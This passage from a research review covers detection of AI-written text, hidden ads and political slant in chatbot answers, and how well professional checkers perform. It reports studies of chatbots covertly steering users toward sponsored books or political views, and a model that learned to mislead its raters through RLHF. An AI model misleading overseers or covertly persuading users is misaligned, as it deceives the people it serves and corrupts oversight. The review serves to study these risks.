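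The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 99.2% but did worst on its own writing, at 94.2%. On the test with GPT-3.5's texts, it made only about two errors in 2,000. The human texts were the same in every test, so it can have wrongly flagged only a few of them. Nearly all its errors on its own writing must therefore have been misses, which means it took about 11% of its own texts for human ones. Some other models recognised their own writing slightly better than that of their contemporaries, and the researchers found no consistent pattern.

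Machine text from 2026 evidently still carries a strong signal, at least when nobody has tried to disguise it. It is less certain how much of that signal exists outside this test. Some of the human texts had gaps left by extracting them from web pages, and GPT-5.5 gave such damage as a reason for calling one text human. An ordinary email or essay has no such marks, so 99% may be too optimistic for everyday use. The judges are also models, and people may not be able to see what the models respond to.

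The judges' explanations offer little help to a person looking for rules. The researchers collected explanations from six of the judges on 20 prompts and searched the explanations for words related to particular cues. The table covers the four judges that caught some machine texts and missed others. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of explanations that mentioned the cue when the judge correctly flagged a machine text, and the second is the percentage when the judge mistook a machine text for human writing.

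| Cue mentioned | Mixtral 8x22B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and formatting | 93 / 61 | 91 / 33 | 90 / 28 | 94 / 41 |
| Generic or abstract language | 73 / 47 | 20 / 11 | 57 / 40 | 87 / 63 |
| Specific detail and evidence | 40 / 66 | 34 / 48 | 33 / 42 | 62 / 78 |
| Coherence and transitions | 83 / 86 | 77 / 67 | 79 / 80 | 63 / 67 |

Judges mentioned structure and generic language more often when they judged a text to be machine-written, and specific detail more often when they judged it to be human-written. They mentioned coherence about equally often for both verdicts, because some treated a clear, orderly text as the work of a thoughtful person and others treated it as formulaic. Even a personal story could support either verdict. Mixtral treated a travel anecdote as a sign of lived experience, while GPT-5.5 described the same anecdote as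 a decorative touch typical of a machine.

The table includes only machine-written texts, so it shows what influenced the judges' verdicts, not how valid each cue is. The word search also counts both "full of specific examples" and "lacks specific examples" as mentions of specific detail. That may be why GPT-5.5, which correctly identified all 120 machine texts in the sample, mentioned specific detail in 92% of its explanations. A model may also produce its explanation after the verdict, without describing what led to it.

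### Cues that work in only one collection

Some software detectors use features that a person could in principle check, such as sentence length and punctuation. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of program on 30 such features and tested whether the programs had learned to recognise machine writing or only the collection they were trained on. The study used two collections. PAN contains essays, news and a good deal of fiction, while COLING has shorter and more varied texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit.

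Programs trained on PAN reached F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.97 on other PAN texts, but only 0.67 to 0.77 on COLING. About 63% of the COLING texts whose errors the researchers analysed were machine-written, and a program that flagged every text in such a mix would score 0.77. Programs trained on COLING scored 0.78 to 0.83 on PAN, slightly better than on their own collection, but flagging every PAN text would score about 0.78, so this is not good evidence of transfer either.

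Pudasaini and colleagues then examined why the best COLING program made mistakes and found that it relied most on the number of paragraphs. The machine texts it caught had a median of one paragraph, and the human texts it cleared had a median of 17. This difference probably reflects how the collection's makers gathered and stored the texts more than who wrote them. The program caught 98% of the machine texts but also flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human ones, a false-alarm rate of 74%, and it would very likely flag a person's Reddit answer typed as one paragraph.

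The programs missed far more texts from some new generators than from others. The best PAN program missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2, but under 1% of those by DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best COLING program missed 3% of GPT-5.2's texts and 18% of Gemini's. A detector that works on one new model may therefore fail on another released around the same time. Combining all four kinds of program gave much better results on a third collection, with F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.87, so at least some of what they learned carries over.

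### Which cues may last longer

Individual words and punctuation marks are the least dependable cues. "Delve" began to decline within weeks of researchers identifying it as a sign of AI writing, and models released within a year or two of each other range from no em dashes to ten per 1,000 words. Both cues are easy to change, because a writer can find every instance with a search and a developer can train a model to stop using them. There is strong evidence, from more than a million abstracts and tens of thousands of medical papers, that their frequency has changed, but the evidence about why is much weaker.

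Some word cues fade more slowly. "Is" and "are" were still becoming rarer in abstracts at the end of 2024, and Geng and Trotta recommend such common words for measuring the influence of models on large numbers of papers. They don't help a reader judge a single text, because nobody would notice that an abstract uses "is" and "are" slightly less often than usual. This is a problem for checklists in general, because untrained readers can use only conspicuous cues, and those are the ones writers and developers are most likely to remove.

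Generic content and uniform structure may last longer as cues than particular words, because fixing them takes more than replacing a word. A writer who wants a less generic report on the library's opening hours has to find out something specific, such as which evening the homework club used to meet. A model can invent a detail like that, but the reader can check it.

Measurements give this idea some support. Pudasaini and colleagues report each feature's average in three collections. One of them, Ghostbuster, contains machine text from GPT-3.5 and Claude, while the other two include text from GPT-4o and other models.

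| Feature (human / machine average) | PAN | COLING | Ghostbuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in sentence length (standard deviation, in words) | 14.7 / 8.6 | 8.9 / 7.9 | 7.6 / 6.1 |
| Linking expressions per text | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.55 | 2.13 / 1.38 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.49 |

Sentence length varied less in machine text than in human text in all three collections, while the other two features changed direction or showed no difference. The gap was large only in PAN, where much of the human text is fiction. The averages don't show how much individual texts overlap, so nobody can tell from them how often a reader using this cue would be right.

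Similar complaints about repetitive, formulaic or generic writing also recur across successive models, from Clark and colleagues' training examples in 2021 to the frequent ChatGPT users of 2025 and the judges in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* in 2026. But the people, models and kinds of text differ, and "generic" may not mean the same thing in each case. Showing that these cues fade more slowly would require human readers to apply one fixed definition of generic or uniform writing to successive generations of models, and nobody has done that yet.

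## Spotting errors and slant inside an AI system's answers

Anyone who asks a chatbot a question knows that a machine wrote the answer. They need to know whether any of it is wrong, and whether the system is steering them towards a product or an opinion. The signs of machine writing can't help with this. If one model wrote the whole answer, its stock phrases and uniform sentences are as likely to appear in a true statement as in a false one (a likelihood ratio of 1). They also don't reveal what the model added on someone's instructions. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) describes adverts that a model works into its answers as hard to distinguish from the rest of the text.

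### Whether recognising AI makes readers more careful

Knowing that a machine wrote something could still help if it made people read more critically. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, tested this with 99 Polish students. Each student read one of three versions of a dialogue in which a user asks an AI assistant about exercise and mental health. GPT-4 wrote all three, matched in length, tone and format. In one version, the assistant's answers were accurate. In another, it claimed that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and can fully replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. In the third, it claimed that contracting muscles generate electromagnetic fields that realign neural pathways.

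On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the credibility of the accurate dialogue at 5.30 on average, the moderately false one at 3.73 and the wildly false one at 3.36. They could therefore tell accurate information from false without stylistic cues, although the difference between the two false versions was not statistically significant.

Recognising the AI made little difference to students' credibility ratings. The 62% who said AI was involved gave an average rating of 4.11, compared with 4.18 for those who thought two people were talking and 4.10 for those who weren't sure. These averages mix accurate and false dialogues, and students who read the accurate one recognised the AI most often. After adjusting for which dialogue they read, students who recognised the AI gave ratings about 0.2 points lower than the rest (a new calculation from the published figures). That gap could easily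 be chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a drop of up to about three-quarters of a point.

Intellectual humility, which here means accepting that one's health beliefs may be wrong, was a better predictor. Humbler students gave lower ratings to the two false dialogues (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46) but not to the accurate one (−0.04). This suggests that they were better at telling false from accurate content, rather than more suspicious in general, but the evidence is thin. Only 33 students read each dialogue, and there was only one dialogue of each kind, so the result may depend on those particular texts.

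*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read policy messages labelled as the work of an AI or a human expert. Most believed the label, but it did not change how persuasive the messages were. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which an AI label did reduce the effect of political arguments.

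### Length, confidence and citations

With no sign to tell true sentences from false ones, people tend to judge an answer by how it reads. Fluency is little help, because current models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Length and confident wording may seem more informative, and Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested both in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

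Researchers showed people a model's answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In the main experiment, 179 people each judged 40 answers. Some answers came with a long explanation of roughly 60 to 115 words, some with a short one of 24 to 34 words, and some with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The researchers also varied whether the wording expressed that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of whether the answer was right.

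Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong. The researchers measured this ability with the AUC, how often people rate a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.50. The table adds the equivalent d′, calculated with the earlier formula for pairs.

| Basis for judging the answer | AUC | d′ |
|---|---|---|
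| Readers, long explanation | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Readers, statement of certainty only | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Readers, the model's ordinary explanation | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| The model's own internal confidence | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.94 to 1.10 |

The last row shows that ordinary explanations leave out something useful to readers, the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer. Readers trusted answers worded "I am not sure" much less than those worded "I am somewhat sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

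A model's tone is therefore a useful cue only if the developer has made it match the model's internal confidence, so that the model says "I am not sure" when that confidence is low. Tone is no help if the model sounds sure of everything. Even well-matched wording did not help people choose better answers to the exam questions, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. When people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

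Long answers may also persuade because they contain more information. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems changed more minds than champion debaters. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. More information is a good reason to change one's mind if it is true, but a reader can't tell whether it is true from the amount.

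False information from an AI can seem as helpful as accurate information. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. People rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy, and afterwards they trusted AI more. The effect was much smaller when the researchers told the model to give only accurate information.

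Citations are a better cue in principle because readers can look them up, but few do. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 people used a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters, and for about two-thirds of them the chatbot's answers included adverts with links. Some took the links for references, and one said the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". Only seven of the 179 clicked on any link. Invented statistics can also persuade people who don't check them. Noels and colleagues describe a study in which a model used plausible but made-up figures to support its side of a debate and shifted opinions more than ordinary human arguments did.

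### Checking a four-sentence answer

The table shows a made-up chatbot answer about whether Facebook's tips for spotting false news work. The answer contains one altered figure and one invented reference. The table also gives two measures based on Choy and Chong's LeSiE checklist, whose cues are word types, simplicity and emotion. The count of letters per word excludes numerals.

| Sentence in the answer | Letters per word | Names and numbers | What the source shows |
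|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook published ten tips for spotting false news in 2017. | 5.1 | 3 of 10 words | Correct |
| In a study of 4,907 Americans, the tips cut belief in false headlines from 32% to 14%. | 4.1 | 4 of 17 words | Wrong: belief fell to 24% |
| The researchers also found that belief in mainstream headlines fell slightly, from 57% to 55%. | 5.5 | 2 of 15 words | Correct |
| Harlow and Venn (2021) found a similar benefit among Canadian teenagers. | 5.5 | 3 of 11 words | No such study |

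The emotion cue doesn't help, because the only strongly negative word, "false", describes the headlines. The first sentence has the largest share of names and numbers, but it is correct. The simplicity cue picks out the sentence with the altered figure, which has the shortest words, but only by luck. Changing 14% back to 24% wouldn't change the sentence's score, so the cue would flag the correct version too.

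To check the answer against its sources, the reader first splits each sentence into separate facts. The second sentence gives the sample size, the participants' nationality, and the level of belief with and without the tips. The published study reports all of these, and only the belief levels in the answer are wrong. The third sentence matches the study's results.

To check the fourth sentence, the reader has to search for the authors' names together with the topic. One failed search doesn't prove that a study is invented, so the reader should also ask the model for the title and search for that. If nothing turns up, the claim has no support. If the study exists, the reader still has to open it, because a model can cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it. When an answer gives no sources, the reader has to find some by reading across several sites.

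This procedure catches both errors but would not catch a misleading selection of facts. The answer leaves out that the tips had no measurable effect in rural India, and that the Americans' gain in discernment had shrunk to about a third within three weeks. A reader who opened the study to check the 14% would probably come across both facts, but might miss them by looking up only the numbers.

### Adverts inside recommendations

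Selection matters most when a company has something to sell. Google extended adverts to the desktop version of its AI-written search summaries in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether people notice when a chatbot promotes particular products in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). They asked 2,012 regular readers of ebooks to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored.

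Afterwards, people said whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. The last column gives the average share of named books that were sponsored, counting anyone who reported no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
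| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Most people missed the bias because they never suspected it. Only 22% reported any bias when the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 15% when it also hid that it was doing so. Those who did report bias usually named the right books: 80% and 68% of the books they named were sponsored. The published figures imply that about 10% of people reported bias when the chatbot only listed sponsored books first. If these reports count as false alarms, d′ (a measure of how well people can tell two cases apart, where 0 is chance) is about 0.5 for ordinary persuasion and 0.25 for hidden persuasion. People could tell the difference a little, but they needed a lot of evidence before reporting bias.

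The slant was visible in the chatbot's wording. When it was promoting sponsored books, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in its descriptions of those books than in its descriptions of others. It also wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book and was 55 percentage points more likely to add caveats about the others. Emotional wording was a very strong sign of which books this chatbot was promoting, although it barely separates true claims from false ones on PolitiFact.

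A shopper can't rely on this pattern as much, because an honest assistant might also write warmly and at length about the book that suits the customer best. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so their comparison can't show how often an honest recommendation would look the same. When the researchers told the model to hide its aim, the difference in length fell to 29 words and the difference in caveats to 38 points.

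People were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the alternatives or described them flatly. Praise was less closely linked to their choices. A reader who looks only for overselling may therefore miss a more important sign, which is that the chatbot mentions a drawback for every other option.

The "Sponsored" labels helped people identify the promoted books but did not significantly reduce how often people chose them. In *Ads that Talk Back*, about half of the people whose answers carried a "Sponsored" link did not notice it. Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with adverts noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer realised that these were adverts. Asking the chatbot did not always help, since one participant complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

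Changing the request may work better than inspecting the answer. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four prompts that users could add when an operator had nudged a model towards sponsored products. The most effective prompt cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. Asking for a table makes the model compare every option on the same points, which leaves less room to describe one in detail and neglect the rest. But this may not work if a company gives its model firmer instructions.

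### Political slant and eight weeks of covert argument

Political slant can be harder to see than a sales pitch. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans discuss unfamiliar political topics and a city budget with GPT-3.5. They had set the model up to be liberal, conservative or neutral, without telling the participants. People moved towards the model's side, even when it was not their own. Democrats who talked to the conservative version, for example, cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5.

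When Fisher and colleagues asked afterwards, 54% of the people who had used a slanted model said it was biased. This figure leaves out people who used a neutral model, so it doesn't show how well people could tell the two apart. Those who spotted the bias seem to have been swayed about as much as those who didn't, although the researchers caution that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

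The slanted and neutral versions used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority. They differed in which aspects of the budget they emphasised, with the conservative version focusing more on security and the liberal one more on fairness. A reader using a checklist of manipulative techniques would therefore have found about as many in the neutral version as in the slanted ones.

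People may not notice the effect on themselves either. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants said that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had shifted their judgements by the same amount.

These experiments gave people a task that invited the model's advice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion in more ordinary use. For four weeks before the experiment began, 3,160 registered voters from three US states used a ChatGPT-like chatbot built for the study. Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot,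 and at the end one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the covert argument and about 21 with the open conversation. The covert effect was barely statistically significant on the full opinion scale, and the 1-point shift was not significant.

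The covert version had few chances to work. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of people never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for everyone. When it did come up, the sentences mentioning it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. But rarity does not fully explain the result, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, and their views shifted no more.

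Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, participants were more likely to say that theirs was trying to persuade them (0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (0.12). These differences are very small, partly because many participants had no covert argument to notice. By the formula used earlier for wording cues, someone who saw only a participant's persuasion rating would correctly guess which chatbot that person had used about 53% of the time. Participants were also slightly less willing than the comparison group to keep using their chatbot or recommend it to a friend.

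People noticed the persuasion far more in the open conversation (1.55 standard deviations on the measure of trying to persuade), but it still changed far more minds. Noticing persuasion is therefore not enough to resist it. The experiment doesn't show that people were wrong to change their minds, since they may recognise an argument and reasonably find it convincing.

The small covert effect that Velez and colleagues found is consistent with the large one in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop. Shoppers wanted a recommendation, so every answer was a chance to steer them, and they had little reason to care which of several appealing books they chose. Velez and colleagues had to wait for a suitable conversation and then change an existing political opinion. Covert steering is probably a greater risk when someone asks a chatbot for help with a decision than when the chatbot inserts an opinion into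 an unrelated answer.

### What a warning can do

Warnings can reduce a chatbot's influence. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some people that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning cut the chatbot's effect on people's beliefs by about half, without significantly lowering their trust in AI in general.

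How a warning describes errors also matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told people either an AI system's rate of accuracy or its risk of error in a medical task. People followed fewer of its incorrect suggestions when they saw the risk of error, although both versions contained the same information.

But a warning can also make people resist good arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and to remain truthful. Some participants first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. ChatGPT was less persuasive with them than with the other participants, even though it had the same instruction to be truthful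 with both groups.

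## Whether checklists help people whose job is to check AI output

Some people check AI output for a living. Raters score a model's answers, and its developer uses the scores to train it. Editors, peer reviewers, examiners and admissions readers often have to decide whether a text is the author's own work. Moderators and intelligence analysts judge posts and pictures that may be fabricated, and their mistakes can have serious consequences. Kamali and colleagues describe how, after a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, someone posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail halted trains for a safety inspection, which delayed 32 services.

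### How professionals do without help

Professional experience doesn't seem to help much. The table shows how often six groups correctly judged whether a person or a machine had produced something. Most of the figures come from Ramos's review.

| Professionals | Number | Material | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lecturers | 63 | Academic writing in the style of German theses | 57% of AI texts, 64% of human ones |
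| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons | 20 | Full research manuscripts | 54% |
| Medical school admissions readers | 17 | Personal statements | 56% |
| Security staff | 21 | Phishing-related content | 57% |
| US intelligence analysts | 32 | Photographs and AI-generated images | About 70% |
| Raters of physical therapy applications | 2 | Personal statements | 97% and 99% |

The lecturers' rates give a d′ of about 0.53, close to the 0.46 for the general participants in the study by Kalashnikova and colleagues. The intelligence analysts did no better than the public, who had scored about 75% on the larger collection that the analysts' images came from.

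*Death of the Personal Statement* (2026) shows one way that experience can mislead. Admissions readers scored essays from 2019 and essays that ChatGPT had written from summaries of them. The readers tended to attribute the better essays to people. But they gave the ChatGPT essays higher marks on average (5.02 out of 7, against 4.67), so a better essay was slightly more likely to be machine-written.

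The two raters who were almost always right judged 50 real statements and 50 written by Google's Gemini. They may have learned to recognise that model's writing patterns, and two people are too few to show what other raters could do.

In another study in Ramos's review, 20 language instructors had only a 28% chance of recognising a machine translation. This hit rate alone doesn't show that they did worse than guessing. If they wrongly flagged less than 28% of the human translations, they had some ability to tell the two apart but were reluctant to suspect a machine.

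Nearly all these studies tested whether professionals could tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text, so the percentages don't show how many factual errors or slanted recommendations someone rating chatbot answers would catch.

### Thirty minutes of training for intelligence analysts

The most careful test of training for professionals used pictures. Kamali and colleagues had 32 US government analysts judge 40 images each, attend a half-hour remote lesson, and then judge 40 more, which produced 2,544 usable judgements. Half of the analysts saw set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half saw them in reverse. The sets mixed real photographs with images from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, most of them in pairs showing similar scenes.

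The lesson used 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones to illustrate five kinds of flaw: impossible anatomy, an over-polished style, objects that could not work, broken physical laws, and scenes that don't fit their time or culture. The real images contained ordinary defects, such as those from file compression, to teach analysts that a flaw alone doesn't prove a machine made the picture. The instructor also warned against relying on any single cue.

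Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mostly because false alarms on real photographs fell by 14.2 points. But in their regression table, the gain appears to be smaller and to come mainly from catching more AI-generated images.

The problem is that they measured the effect as the difference between the two groups' improvements. Both groups had the lesson, so any shared benefit cancels out, and what remains mostly reflects set A being easier than set B. A better measure compares how analysts did on a set before the lesson with how other analysts did on the same set after it. The table gives this comparison, calculated here from the published coefficients, so each figure may be off by a point or two.

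| Images | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, all | 72% | 78% | 6 points |
| Set B, all | 68% | 73% | 5 points |
| Set A, real photographs | 67% | 71% | 4 points |
| Set B, real photographs | 61% | 63% | 2 points |
| Set A, AI-generated | 78% | 87% | 9 points |
| Set B, AI-generated | 77% | 84% | 7 points |

On this reading, accuracy rose by five or six points. The share of AI-generated images that analysts caught rose by about eight points, and the share of real images they wrongly flagged fell by about three. The paper's signal detection analysis supports this reading. It found a statistically significant rise of 0.36 in d′, and analysts became slightly more inclined to call images AI-generated. If most of the gain had come from fewer false alarms, they would have become less inclined to do so.

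This result is still useful. The analysts became no worse at recognising real photographs, and perhaps a little better, whereas the face training by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, made people worse at recognising real faces. The analysts also explained their verdicts more specifically. Before the lesson they wrote comments such as "something looks off", and afterwards one noted that "chair seats don't levitate, usually".

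Analysts with no experience in digital forensics gained 9.2 points, while those with more than a year gained 2.0. Each group had only about ten people, so the difference may be due to chance.

Every analyst had the lesson, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice. Analysts got no feedback on their answers, but Loth and colleagues found that people judging news improved over their first 15 to 20 items without any training. The analysts took the second test straight after the lesson and were not tested again.

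### Why the result may not carry over to text or to lists

The lesson taught people to notice details that couldn't appear in a real photograph, such as a door that opens onto empty space. Text has few equivalents, because a chatbot's invented reference looks like a real one and a biased summary may contain only true sentences.

The analysts also had an expert who showed them dozens of annotated examples and had them practise on new ones, whereas written lists alone helped little in the experiments described earlier.

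The closest test of written instructions for professionals judging text is *DEDICAITE*, in which scholars judged whether students or ChatGPT had written academic texts. Scholars given dedicated instructions were right 66% of the time, compared with 63.8% for those without them, a difference that was not significant. The instructions seemed to help scholars outside the humanities, where those who had them were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for those who didn't. Since the overall gain was only about two points, humanities scholars probably did worse with the instructions, unless the mix of disciplines differed between the groups. There is no obvious reason why the same advice would mislead humanities scholars but help others, so the subgroup result needs to be replicated.

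Scholars tended to agree that a text had detailed argument, a recurring theme and little redundancy when they had correctly recognised it as a student's, and to disagree when they had correctly recognised it as ChatGPT's. These traits could be useful signs, but the scholars answered questions about them after giving their verdict, so they may have been justifying that verdict.

### When almost every item is genuine

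Experiments usually make about half of the items fake. The share is far lower in most checking jobs, so a checklist that looks reasonable in an experiment can produce mostly false alarms on the job.

Suppose a team checks 1,000 AI outputs, 20 of which contain planted falsehoods or slant. The table shows the results for two imaginary checkers. It also shows what the results would be if the analysts' average rates before and after their lesson held for 1,000 images, 20 of them AI-generated.

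| Checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Targets found, of 20 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 40% | 12 | 392 | 3% |
| Strong | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Analysts before the lesson | 78% | 36% | 16 | 353 | 4% |
| Analysts after the lesson | 86% | 33% | 17 | 323 | 5% |

The weak checker flags 404 outputs. A random selection of 404 would contain about eight manipulated ones, and the checker finds only four more than that. If investigating each flag takes ten minutes, the weak checker's flags take 67 hours to investigate and the strong checker's take about 11.

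The weak checker can't fix this by becoming stricter. A hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40% give a d′ of about 0.5. If the checker raises the cut-off until they flag only 5% of genuine outputs, their hit rate falls to about 13%, and they find two or three manipulated outputs instead of 12. The strong checker has a d′ of 2.9, higher than the older adults in Moore and Hancock's study reached after their course.

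Even the strong checker is wrong about nearly three-quarters of the flagged outputs. When only 2% of outputs are manipulated, half of the flags will be right only if the likelihood ratio is 49. A checker who catches 60% of the manipulated outputs would then have to wrongly flag no more than about 1.2% of the genuine ones. A flag at this stage is therefore a reason to investigate, and an organisation that treats it as proof of manipulation will mostly punish honest work.

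### Tired checkers and convincing answers

A checker's error rates may also change during a shift. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy declined after about 30 items, as participants increasingly called items fake by default. If tiredness raised the strong checker's false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%, false alarms would double from 49 to 98.

The figure of 30 items is not a sound basis for setting the length of a shift. Participants were members of the public, not professional checkers. Loth and colleagues report that people judged a median of 12 items each and that three-quarters judged no more than 22, so few can have gone past 30. The published totals also conflict with that median, because 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants is only about two each. An organisation could find its own limit by mixing items with known answers into the work and tracking when checkers' accuracy on them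 falls.

Checkers can also trust a system too much, which researchers call automation bias. This may happen because the system's errors are so rare that checking seems pointless, or because its answers read well. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study trusted long explanations more, and the admissions readers gave ChatGPT's essays higher marks, which suggests that professionals also respond to polished writing.

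The problem could be worse for raters, because if they approve an answer that is wrong but convincing, training rewards the model for producing more like it. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training a model on people's preferences. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long passage, or its solutions to programming problems.

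After the training, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs, so the hit rate fell by the same amounts. A checklist of surface cues would be especially vulnerable to this kind of training, since a model can earn approval by producing the cues that raters look for.

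In 2025, researchers who examined the code reported on the forum LessWrong that bugs had made the training unrealistic. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The mechanism remains plausible, but the figures of 24 and 18 points are not a reliable estimate of how ordinary training affects raters.

### Software detectors and false accusations

Software can recognise machine-written text better than people can. Kalashnikova and colleagues' two detectors were 88% accurate, well above their human participants, and leading language models have been even more accurate when used as judges. However, the accuracy of commercial products varies greatly.

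University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) describes a test of the five most popular commercial AI-text detectors. Patrick Traynor and colleagues collected about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer security conferences before ChatGPT existed, and had language models write a version of each. Individual detectors wrongly flagged between 0.05% and 68.6% of the human papers and missed between 0.3% and 99.6% of the machine-written ones.

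Two of the five tools performed well at first, but reliability fell sharply when the researchers told the models to use more complex vocabulary. Traynor concludes that nobody should use these tools to settle individual cases, because "people's careers are on the line".

The research organisation Epoch AI got better results from the versions of three detectors available in June 2026. It tested them on 495 pre-2022 passages by established writers and on passages by three leading models. The models wrote one set of passages from a simple prompt and another with five passages by a real author to imitate.

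| Detector | Human passages flagged | Missed, simple prompt | Missed, imitation | Missed, imitation of scientific writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% | 29% |

The best detectors therefore seldom mislabel established writers' work as AI-written, but anyone who gives an AI a few writing samples to imitate has a fair chance of avoiding detection. Zero false positives in 495 passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or 60 mislabeled texts for every 10,000 written by humans. The limit may be higher, because the passages came from only 99 people.

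Originality.ai's errors were concentrated in fiction, where it flagged 10% of the human-written passages. If one in ten stories submitted to a magazine were machine-written from a simple prompt, nearly half of the writers the detector flagged would have written their own stories.

People who write in a second language may be at greater risk of having their work wrongly flagged as AI-written than Epoch AI's well-known authors. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors judged 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. Detectors have changed since, so that rate may not apply to current ones.

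*Style as a Confound* (2026) gives newer evidence that style still affects the scores. It compared 135,389 documents before and after professional editing, using 13 detectors. Some detectors gave the edited version a lower AI score and others a higher one, although the author and content were the same. The changes were large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13.

A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on its settings. Some detectors can label a text "mixed", or partly human and partly AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-alarm rates for Pangram and GPTZero on application essays written before ChatGPT, when only an "AI" label counted as a detection. When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose about tenfold. An examiner who reads "98% AI-generated"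 may not know whether the figure is the probability that AI was used or the share of the text that AI wrote.

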